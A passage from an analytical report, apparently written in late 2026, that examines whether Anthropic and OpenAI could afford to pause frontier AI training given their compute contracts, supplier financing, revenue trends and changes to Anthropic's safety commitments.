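Managers also care about profit long before cash runs out. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Investors noticed at once, even though Anthropic had more cash than almost any other company in the world. A year of flat revenue would turn that small loss into one of tens of billions of dollars. Nobody could force Anthropic to end a pause because of such a loss, but its new shareholders and employees who own shares would have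 reason to ask it to.

### OpenAI's losses and its uncertain total

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Its adjusted operating costs were therefore about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026), and an operating loss is not the same as the cash a company uses.

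OpenAI would have to more than double its revenue to break even without cutting costs. Anthropic needs about as much growth, but OpenAI needs it to cover what it already spends. OpenAI's bills will also rise, for example when the first phase of the Ohio campus opens, which is not due until 2028.

OpenAI has published no balance sheet, so outsiders can only roughly estimate its runway from its last big funding round. It closed that $122 billion round in March 2026, with Amazon committing up to $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, according to Morningstar's *Ahead of IPOs, AI giants keep making circular deals*. If OpenAI had received all of it and the adjusted loss were all cash, $122 billion would pay for about eleven quarters of losses at the third-quarter rate. The real figure could be well below that because OpenAI has already used some of the money and Amazon's commitment was a maximum,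 though OpenAI may also have had other cash.

Estimates of OpenAI's commitments vary. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts, including those that state only a maximum, and puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion. The largest are about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. In September, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, used a figure of $750 billion. Rolfes told Morningstar that OpenAI owed more than $1.15 trillion to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. AIStockWire counts about $690 billion in contracts with those three companies, so Rolfes must be including something that AIStockWire leaves out, perhaps plans or options for further capacity.

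AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, but this does not show that Anthropic has less freedom than OpenAI. Anthropic had to disclose its main terms before it could sell shares, while most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms and may be just as hard to cancel.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
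| Adjusted operating profit or loss | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Signed compute contracts, by AIStockWire's count | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Contracts as a multiple of yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate | About 10 | About 18 |
| Marked non-cancellable | $441.7 billion | Not disclosed |

The multiples exaggerate the difference, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Even so, OpenAI probably has the shorter runway. It loses more money and, as far as outsiders can tell, has committed to at least as much spending.

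The Wall Street Journal reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had warned that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. OpenAI disputed the report, and its revenue has since grown by almost half in a quarter. But the reported warning matches the argument Anthropic makes in its prospectus.

Late deliveries could also give OpenAI some relief, since a lab usually starts paying when the capacity opens. That relief now looks less likely with Oracle, its largest supplier. Oracle announced on 20 November that it had raised all the money it needed to perform its OpenAI contract, partly from its own vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

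### What any long contract would do

Most of this pressure would exist even if none of Anthropic's suppliers had invested in it. A lab could avoid long contracts by renting compute for short periods, but it would pay more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and blamed the extra cost for most of its operating loss. Anthropic plans to replace much of this short-term capacity with long-term capacity from Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases dedicated equipment and data centres.

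Moving from short-term rentals to five-year leases will have mixed effects on Anthropic's ability to pause. A lab that rents half its compute for a few months at a time can cut its bill in half within a few months of stopping. Under five-year leases, Anthropic will pay less for each chip but will have to keep paying during a pause.

### What supplier money adds

Supplier money matters if it lets a lab commit to more compute than it otherwise could. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic could pay about $49 billion a year for compute after its other costs, so bills up to that level create no need for growth. Its obligations from October 2027 average $68 billion a year more than that. The effect of supplier money depends on how much of that excess exists because suppliers backed it.

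A low estimate includes only the nearly $50 billion of debt that Epoch AI traced. If the $34.5 billion for chips is repaid over the five-year lease and the $15.2 billion for buildings over ten years, repayments come to about $8 billion a year before interest, or about an eighth of the $68 billion.

A high estimate assumes that every Anthropic Direct lease depends on a supplier. Forlini reports rent on those leases of $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year, a little over a third of the $68 billion. This estimate is probably too high, since some lenders have already lent without a guarantee, and more might now that Anthropic's revenue is several times larger.

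Neither estimate includes the ordinary cloud contracts, where the effect of supplier money is harder to judge. Without Amazon's investment, Anthropic might have signed a smaller contract or gone to another cloud company. It might also have signed the same contract anyway, because it was short of compute and its sales were growing fast. The contract requires the same payments whatever led Anthropic to sign it.

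The November share sale suggests that supplier money has become less important to Anthropic. Public investors paid the company $91.6 billion, and the seven suppliers paid $26 billion. Without the suppliers' money, Anthropic would run out of cash in September 2030 in the flat-revenue case with all costs included, instead of lasting to the end of that year. A year earlier, when Anthropic was much smaller, the suppliers' backing probably determined how much compute it could sign for.

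Suppliers have also given Anthropic cash, which makes a pause easier. If Microsoft and Nvidia have paid everything they announced, the payments from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia and the November purchases total about $69 billion, enough to cover the gap for one year if revenue stays flat. The bills that depend on supplier backing would total between $36 billion and $106 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030, so the suppliers have given Anthropic at least about two-thirds as much cash as they have added to its bills.

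A lab receives the supplier's money at the start of the deal, and the bills come later. If it pauses soon after receiving the money, it is better off than it would have been without the deal. If it spends the money on growth for three years and then wants to stop, it will have larger bills and none of the supplier's money left to pay them. OpenAI is already spending its investors' money to cover its losses, so it will probably reach that point sooner than Anthropic.

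## Whether growth requires ever larger models

Anthropic needs to roughly double its revenue to cover its bills through the end of 2030. It could try to do this by selling its existing models to more customers and for more uses, or by training stronger ones. If existing models can bring in most of the growth, Anthropic could plan for a training pause as it would for any other setback. But if customers pay mainly for the newest and best model, a pause would stop revenue from growing, and perhaps shrink it, while the bills kept rising.

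### Where Anthropic's compute goes

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The lab whose accounts Gan examined was probably Anthropic, since OpenAI has published none. If so, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the compute and infrastructure spending, or $2.4 billion, and everything else, chiefly research and training, took at least $6.5 billion.

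The share of Anthropic's spending that goes to serving customers seems to have fallen. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so inference was 40 percent of the total. Those figures rest on projections The Information reported before the year ended, and they may include spending on free users, which Gan leaves out. Even so, the change is large. Anthropic earned about $1.70 per dollar spent on inference in 2025 and at least $6.70 per dollar spent on paying customers in the first half of 2026.

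Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than half of research compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments. A pause that stopped only the final runs would free a minority of a lab's research chips, and it would achieve little if the lab continued the experiments that make its next model stronger.

### What the idle chips could earn

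If Anthropic had stopped all its research in the first half of 2026 and offered the $6.5 billion of capacity this freed to customers at half the usual price, it would have covered the full cost of that capacity by filling about 30 percent of it. That would have meant selling about 80 percent more capacity than it did. The actual percentages would be somewhat higher, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners even though the partners keep a share.

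Customers have increased their spending by more than that in a few months. According to the company's own figures, collected by Willison (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April, then reached $47 billion in May. But Anthropic was releasing new models throughout that period, so its growth is a poor guide to what customers would buy from a lab that had stopped releasing them.

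Computing capacity is also worth much less if only part of the expected demand arrives. Labs charge by the token, typically a word or part of a word. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a study in which producing a million tokens on identical Nvidia chips cost between $0.21 and $15.25, depending largely on how busy the chips were.

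A lab could instead rent its chips to someone else. In their first deal, for example, SpaceX rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a site with more than 200,000 chips built by its AI developer, xAI. Meta is setting up a similar business, and Matsuoka calls both companies "former AI labs". There are plenty of other possible tenants, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But neoclouds' share prices fell sharply when Meta and xAI entered the rental market, which suggests that investors expected rents to fall.

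The tenant in the Colossus deal was a rival lab. If Anthropic paused because it thought the next generation of models was dangerous, and rented its chips to OpenAI to pay its bills, it would be helping OpenAI build those models.

Anthropic could also halve its compute bill by letting its short-term rentals expire. If Gan's 27 percent also held for the third quarter of 2026, the remaining half would be almost twice what Anthropic spent on serving customers. So if it paused, Anthropic could cut its current bill substantially without turning customers away, although the long-term capacity it has ordered would still arrive.

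### Customers who follow the best model

Many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which model is better at a task, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so a few such moves could matter. Customers also shift spending for reasons unrelated to model quality. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

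The best test so far is the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent, down from 144 percent in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to relative model quality. Users disliked three of Anthropic's models in a row, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions customers' objections to the data-retention terms of another Anthropic model, Fable, and claims that usage dips in the summer.

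The slowdown looks milder in dollars. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Price cuts account for about $600 million of the $1.4 billion difference. Everything else, including OpenAI's better model, accounts for the remaining $800 million or so, which is 5 percent of third-quarter revenue. This estimate understates the revenue lost to those other causes, because in a market growing so fast the third quarter should have added more than the second. Still, Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half even though it lost its lead for a few months.

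Anthropic released new models throughout that quarter, so it was never far behind. A lab that paused for a year would miss several rounds of releases, and no leading lab has tried that. The closest examples are xAI and Meta, which had weaker models than the leaders and now rent out chips. But neither paused, and neither depends on selling models as much as Anthropic does, so they show only that a trailing lab's chips may be worth more to another company.

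### Prices for a model that stands still

Anthropic charges much more for its strongest models. Sacra lists prices per million output tokens of $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If rivals overtook Fable 5.1 and Anthropic had to sell it at the Opus price, its revenue per output token from Fable would fall by 60 percent.

Competition from cheaper models could have a similar effect. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run the models. One of these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. According to Matsuoka, it matches or beats the leading closed models on tests of long coding and agent tasks, at about a sixth of the serving price.

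Serving costs are falling too. Gartner, a research firm, expects the cost of running a very large model to fall by more than 90 percent between 2025 and 2030, or at least 37 percent a year, as R&D World reported. If rivals forced a paused lab to pass all of that saving on to customers, the lab would have to sell about 58 percent more tokens each year to keep its revenue level. To double its revenue over four years, it would have to sell almost 90 percent more each year. But Gartner expects labs to keep much of the saving. It also notes that AI agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as chatbots, so token sales could grow that fast without many new customers.

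Matsuoka reaches a similar figure for the whole industry. Token sales must roughly double every year for four years, and the best models must keep their high prices, for the announced data centres to pay for themselves. If chips and software improve more slowly than expected, the required growth falls to about 60 percent a year, because each token then uses more of the new capacity.

The high prices of the best models matter most for capacity bought in 2028 and 2029, when Anthropic's bills will be climbing steeply. In Matsuoka's model, if those prices hold, that capacity breaks even when 10 to 17 percent of its tokens sell at them. If cheap models push those prices down and memory chips stay scarce, the share has to be 21 to 38 percent. Matsuoka thinks 10 to 20 percent is realistic. A lab that paused would gradually lose the ability to charge the high prices, so in a long pause the last capacity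 to arrive would be the hardest to pay for.

### AI that helps build better AI

Anthropic states in its prospectus that its ability to develop and sell frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini reported. Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

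If Anthropic is right, a lab that paused for a year would fall more than a year behind a rival that kept going. The rival's models would speed up its research, so it would get its next model sooner, and that model would speed up the research again.

A company has good reason to list every possible risk in a prospectus, because investors may sue over one it left out. The claim is therefore weaker evidence than sales figures would be, and nobody has yet shown how much automated research adds to a lab's revenue. But Anthropic is also describing its own strategy, and automated research is the work that safety proposals would most often slow. Anthropic could adopt IFP's version of pacing and keep all its present customers, but it would give up what it tells investors it needs to win.

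### Growth without a stronger model

Much of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers giving it more work. Sacra explains that an agent may call a model many times to finish one job, so a customer's spending can rise with the number and length of its tasks even if it adds no users. Anthropic also charges $0.08 an hour to run customers' agents on its own systems and sells subscriptions with higher usage limits. None of this requires a bigger model, though customers hand over longer tasks when a better model can finish them.

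Some customers want cheaper AI more than better AI. In June 2026, Axios reported a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, many of which had found that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the complaint about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the research firm Forrester, predicted that Anthropic would make its coding tool cheaper to run before making it more capable. A paused lab could do that work, since it needs no new frontier model. But Anthropic's spending does not yet suggest that it is economizing. Its compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third.

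Customers may also find it hard to leave a lab. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in AI, argues that a business spends months connecting a model to its systems, rewriting instructions for it and getting security approval, and would have to repeat much of that to switch. The paper compares this with Google's search engine, which kept its users although changing took one click. But the argument depends on models no longer improving much, and they have improved a great deal since October 2025. The paper predicts that if more compute keeps producing better models, the labs with the most training capacity will have a lasting advantage. Customers' habit of moving work between OpenAI and Anthropic fits that prediction better than it fits lock-in.

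Better methods could replace some of the compute. Matsuoka estimates that developers can now match the previous generation of frontier models for tens of millions of dollars by training open models further, partly on the output of stronger models. That cost may fall to about $5 million by 2030, while the cost of a frontier training run may rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. A lab that keeps scaling will therefore pay more each time for an advantage that others can match for less, and at some point the next model may not earn back its cost.

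Such methods weaken the link between revenue and compute. But a lab that pauses could use only those that make existing models cheaper to run, because developing a dangerous model for less money does not make it safer.

### Long lead times

Scaling may slow for all labs anyway. Epoch AI argued, with figures from mid-2025, that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A lab can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and at around $300 billion a lab may have to wait four or five years for new chip factories. Epoch AI also expected investors to check the returns on each step before paying for the next. On past trends, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of compute in about 2030, but Epoch AI's adjusted estimate was about 2035.

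This would make a pause less damaging to a lab. If each new generation takes longer, a lab that stops for a year falls fewer generations behind. Its rivals also cannot quickly order enough new chips to serve its customers, though they could switch some of their research chips to that work.

The slowdown had not appeared by the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year, compared with the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI estimated in 2025. Anthropic avoided part of the delay by renting a site that xAI had already built. Labs have also signed for capacity years ahead, although Epoch AI expected them to wait for returns at each step. Long lead times slow a lab's rivals, but they also explain why the lab has so many payment commitments it cannot cancel.

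### One lab pausing, or all of them

The invented lab from earlier pays $8 billion a year, earns $5 billion and expects $3 billion more from its next model. A better model from a rival could cost it $1 billion. In this version of the example, it has one rival with the same figures.

| | The lab's yearly revenue | Shortfall against its bills |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs keep training | $8 billion | None |
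| The lab pauses alone | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Both labs pause | $5 billion | $3 billion |

If both labs pause, neither has a better model to draw away the other's customers, so each keeps its existing revenue. But the rival's new model accounts for only $1 billion of the $4 billion shortfall. The lab had counted on the other $3 billion when it signed its contracts, and pausing means it won't earn that money even if the rival pauses too. An agreement to pause would keep the lab from losing customers to its rival, but the lab would still have to pay for its commitments, including any it could sign only because a supplier backed them.

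The difference between pausing alone and pausing jointly grows with time, because a lab that pauses alone may lose more customers every year. For Anthropic, losing a third of its revenue each year would shorten its runway by at least sixteen months compared with a joint pause in which revenue stayed flat. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

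The one financial drawback of a joint pause is that half of the invented lab's capacity, which costs $3 billion a year, would stand idle. If the lab paused alone, it might rent all of that to its rival at cost and cut its shortfall to $1 billion. If both paused, the rival would have spare chips of its own, so the joint pause would leave the lab better off in the first year only if it could earn more than $2 billion from its idle chips, probably by serving customers. Anthropic has said that demand has exceeded its capacity, and it earns several times what it spends on serving, so earning that much looks achievable at first. It would get harder as more labs cut their prices to fill their chips.

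A pause by all labs would also have to include the developers of open models. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused, their customers would at first have no better model to switch to. Chinese developers could then catch up at a small fraction of the original cost and sell the same work for less. The three labs would keep most of their revenue until that happened, which may not take long for coding and agent work, based on Matsuoka's account of GLM-5.2.

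## What suppliers and lenders lose if a lab slows

The companies that build capacity for a lab can lose money from a pause even if the lab pays every bill. If the lab stops training but keeps paying for all its capacity, its suppliers lose only the orders it would have placed later. If it also wants less capacity, they are left with chips and buildings they have already ordered. If it stops paying altogether, the suppliers' lenders lose money too.

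### How the losses would spread

A neocloud would probably be the first company in trouble, since it borrows heavily and may have only a few tenants. Suppose one buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and a five-year, $8 billion loan at 8 percent interest. It rents the chips to a lab for $3 billion a year. Running them costs $500 million a year and loan payments take about $2 billion, which leaves the neocloud about $500 million. After one year, the lab stops paying.

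If another tenant takes the chips at the same rent, there are no further losses. If the rent is one-sixth lower, the neocloud has no surplus left. If it is 30 percent lower, the neocloud falls $400 million a year short of what it owes.

In a glut, rents could fall much further, because companies whose older chips have already paid for themselves could still make money at rents too low for buyers of new chips to recover their costs. Serving a model mostly means moving data out of a chip's memory, so Matsuoka measures cost per petabyte (a million gigabytes) moved. By that measure, a company that buys new chips in 2026 needs about 17 cents to recover its costs, while a company with paid-off chips needs only about 5 cents to cover power and operations.

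The neocloud still owes about $6.6 billion. If it defaults and its lenders can sell the chips for only $5 billion, they lose $1.6 billion. If a chipmaker had guaranteed that the chips would be worth $6 billion, it would pay $1 billion of that loss and the lenders would bear the other $600 million. The chipmaker pays most on such a guarantee when its products have lost value, which is probably also when it is selling fewer new chips.

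Guarantees on buildings are safer than guarantees on chips, because computing equipment ages within a few years while buildings can house whatever chips come next. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, with about two-thirds going on computing equipment and a third on property and power. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio covers buildings and Broadcom's guarantee of Anthropic's debt covers chips, so Broadcom could lose a larger share of the amount it has guaranteed.

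Suppliers would probably lose more from missed sales than from guarantees, as they did in telecom. At the Ohio campus, Nvidia expects each generation of chips to bring in more revenue than the most it could owe under its guarantee.

Share prices could fall before any of this happened, because investors value companies on the sales they expect. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned on 10 November that disappointing returns from AI could set off a large fall in share prices (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction*, 2026). If a leading lab announced that its next model was too dangerous to train, investors might react the same day.

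Lenders would then charge everyone more. The Fed found that by October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, about five times the total for all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). If they had to borrow that much again at a rate one percentage point higher, they would pay an extra $6.8 billion a year in interest. Labs would pay part of it through higher rents on new capacity. The change would affect OpenAI sooner than Anthropic, because OpenAI needs new money to cover its losses.

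A lab that paused alone might welcome the resulting rise in financing costs, since it would also slow its rivals. But it would slow the labs with the weakest finances most, whether or not they had the most dangerous models, and those labs might save money by cutting safety research.

A slump could also happen without any lab pausing. Matsuoka puts a 25 percent chance on a crash in which cheap models pull prices down and token sales grow too slowly to pay for the new data centres. If a lab then found a safety problem, it would have to ask for leniency from suppliers already losing money.

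### What the central banks found

The Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026 was its first to include a section on borrowing for data centres. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarises the Fed's account of circular financing. Chipmakers often guarantee the residual value of the chips that a neocloud or lab pledges as security for a loan, and chipmakers and hyperscalers often own shares in the same borrowers. The Fed concluded that a downturn could cost these suppliers far more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

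The Fed also compared the data-centre boom with the telecom boom of the 1990s and said investment may soon grow faster than it did then. Until this year, hyperscalers could pay for much of the building from their strong cash flow. But Van Nieuwerburgh expects five of the largest cloud and technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

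The Fed's most quoted figure, $3 trillion, covers promises by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. In a speech in Milan on 16 November, Fed governor Michael Barr called it a "potential maximum nominal value". The total counts payments due over decades at face value, including some that the companies will owe only if another company fails.

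Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and arrived at $3.18 trillion.

| Promise | Amount | If a lab stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | The supplier still owes the rent |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | The supplier still has to buy |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | The supplier may have to pay, up to the cap |

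Guarantees make up only about 4 percent of the total, or 7 percent with the Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia signed after the date of the filings. Even if every guarantee had to be paid in full, the $220 billion would be little more than a quarter of what Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies to invest in 2026.

Most of the rest is not circular. Microsoft has signed $329 billion of leases that have yet to begin, and it will owe that rent whether or not OpenAI and Anthropic keep buying. Some of the commitments have little to do with labs. Alphabet's, for example, include energy and content. But the two labs have signed about $1.4 trillion of compute contracts, by AIStockWire's count, and the suppliers are probably relying on much of that money to pay for what they have ordered. They would face this risk even if they had never bought shares in a lab.

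Supplier financing also makes the losses harder to trace. Barr warned that complicated financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides." He added that these financing obligations have grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). High-yield bond funds, life insurers and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt, including business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller businesses. According to 樊, these companies' share prices had already fallen, investors were withdrawing more than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals.

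The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities. This is the total they have at stake, not a forecast of losses, and the Fed judged the banking system sound, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

The European Central Bank (ECB) reached a similar view of European banks five days later. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that a fall in AI assets would not hurt banks much directly but could reach them through funds and insurers. He also warned that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge." Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that euro area investors are exposed because technology companies now also borrow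 in euros. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB thought worries about financing or competition from cheaper models could undermine the high profit forecasts behind AI share prices. Cheaper models would also take customers from a lab during a long pause.

John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August that the borrowing did not worry him much because companies with high earnings were doing it, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Microsoft and Alphabet have high earnings, but neoclouds do not, and Williams spoke before Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantee. In the same article, Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, said the data-centre boom was less than half the size of the housing boom, which peaked at 6.6 percent of GDP. Apollo manages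 funds that lent money for Anthropic's chips, so it has an interest in the boom continuing. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment will average about 3.6 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032, which is just over half the housing peak but would last for eight years.

### Who would resist a pause

Chipmakers have the simplest reason to resist a slowdown. They earn mainly from new orders, and a lab that pauses needs fewer new chips even if it pays for all the old ones.

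Lenders care less about growth. A lender to the hypothetical neocloud gets the same $2 billion a year whether the lab trains a new model or not. It would object to a pause only if it expected the lab's revenue to fall too low to cover the rent, and it might even prefer a lab that stopped spending on research. A lender to a half-built data centre, however, needs the lab to move in before any rent arrives.

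Governments would worry about growth as well as financial stability. If data-centre construction exceeds 3 percent of GDP a year, a government that ordered a long pause could cause a recession. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that the Fed's staff had begun modelling AI scenarios, including one in which AI disappoints.

A government that had guaranteed the debt would have still more reason to resist ordering a pause, because it could lose money from one. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, predicts that the US government will end up bearing the risk on private AI loans because the chips securing them lose value so quickly. This is speculation, and evidence from the Ohio campus does not yet support it. SB Energy, the developer, has said that it has no agreement with any government body on funding the site's power plants.

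### Why a supplier might renegotiate

A supplier that doesn't want the lab to pause may still prefer a late payment to a bankrupt customer. In the earlier example, a supplier owns $10 billion of a lab's shares and sells it $2 billion of capacity a year for five years. If the lab pauses in the first year and asks to pay that year's bill twelve months late, waiting would cost the supplier $180 million at 9 percent interest, the rate on Broadcom's loans to Anthropic. The table compares this with forcing the lab into bankruptcy, assuming that its shares become worthless and the supplier recovers none of what it is owed.

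| What the supplier does | Loss if it owns $10 billion of shares | Loss if it owns none |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts payment a year late | $0.18 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Forces bankruptcy and finds a new tenant at the same price | $10 billion | None |
| Forces bankruptcy and finds a new tenant at 30 percent less | $13 billion | $3 billion |

In a slump, a supplier would do better to wait, whether or not it owns shares in the lab. The shares matter in a boom, when a supplier without them could replace the lab at no cost. But a lab might not need much leniency in a boom, because it could ask to cancel and let the supplier rent the capacity to someone else.

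Google's position with Anthropic is similar, on a far larger scale. At PitchBook's $1.42 trillion valuation of Anthropic, Google's 14 percent stake would be worth about $200 billion, or somewhat less if the November share sale diluted it. That is well above the $121.3 billion minimum that Anthropic has agreed to spend with Google, so Google has more to lose as a shareholder than as a supplier if Anthropic fails.

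The same stake gives Google a reason to dislike a pause. If news of a pause cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, Google would lose about $20 billion, more than Anthropic's average minimum annual payment to Google. Google would probably be flexible about the bills to keep Anthropic in business, and it would probably also press Anthropic to resume training.

Owning shares in a customer gives a supplier less reason to forgive a bill than to postpone it. If Google wrote off $1 billion and Anthropic became worth $1 billion more, Google's stake would gain only $140 million, and other shareholders would get the rest. Anthropic also has several large suppliers, and each would prefer that another one made the concession. Google would therefore be more likely to postpone payments than to cancel them, unless it thought Anthropic would otherwise fail.

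A supplier must also be able to afford a delay in payment. The hypothetical neocloud keeps $500 million a year, so it could not go twelve months without a $3 billion rent payment. Lucent cut off Winstar partly because Lucent itself was short of cash. Nvidia and Google could wait, but a lab that rents from a neocloud would need the neocloud's lenders to agree to the delay as well.

### Capacity that has changed hands

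Colossus 1, the xAI site that SpaceX rented to Anthropic, is the best evidence of what happens to unwanted capacity. SpaceX has since signed more leases with Google and the AI developer Reflection AI, according to Matsuoka. Anthropic's rent would come to $15 billion over a year, while a new site drawing the same 300 megawatts would cost about $12 billion to build, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate.

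SpaceX lost nothing by giving up the chips. Anthropic paid a high price for capacity it could get quickly, and neocloud shareholders bore the fall in share prices. But chips were scarce at the time. If several labs paused together, they would all be looking for tenants at once. SpaceX also took on some of the risk of a later slump, because Anthropic could leave the first contracts at short notice.

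Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI also shrank, and neither company owed the other anything because the plan was never binding. Nvidia's later support in Ohio suggests it wanted to keep OpenAI as a customer even on changed terms. That is weak evidence of how Nvidia would treat a lab that paused, since OpenAI planned to buy more chips throughout.

Some guarantees already set out what happens if a lab's revenue falls short. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, points out that Google's backing for the leases on Anthropic's data centres in Kentucky can also give Google rights to the capacity, much as Nvidia and Broadcom gain rights through their own guarantees. This arrangement protects the landlord and its lenders, and could spare the lab a bankruptcy.

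If Anthropic stopped training for safety reasons and could no longer pay rent on its data centres, Google could take them over and use them to train its own next frontier model, which could defeat the purpose of the pause.

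## What labs have done with their safety commitments

Suppliers may want labs to keep training, but the lock-in claim holds only if pressure from suppliers, or the bills labs owe them, changes what labs do. Since 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their safety policies, held back models, stopped some training and asked governments to help them slow down. Each of these decisions has three possible motives: money owed to suppliers, competition from other labs, and a changed view of the risks.

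These motives should lead to different behaviour. A lab worried about its bills would resist even a slowdown that all its rivals joined, because it would still have to pay them. A lab worried about competition would refuse to slow down alone but might agree to slow down if others did. A lab that had changed its mind about the risks would probably change its tests and safeguards, and would be able to explain why.

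### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels, copying the system laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic promised to test a model each time its "effective compute" (training compute, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. If a test showed that the model was close to the next level and the safeguards for that level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. In its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

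Anthropic mostly kept to the policy when level 3 first applied. In May 2025 it could no longer show that its newest models were too weak to help people make biological weapons, so it introduced the level 3 safeguards, at what it later called "reasonable costs". That same month it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said this would make little difference to the risk because few employees could carry out such a theft.

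An earlier change bears more directly on money. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. By May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* no longer included that promise and instead committed the company to writing and practising procedures for pausing training. Anthropic probably dropped the financial promise in October 2024, when it reworked that part of the policy, but its summary of the changes does not mention the removal.

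Supplier bills are unlikely to be why Anthropic dropped its published promise to keep enough money for a pause, because it signed nearly all its large contracts later. But the promise was gone by then, so outsiders could not accuse Anthropic of breaking it.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

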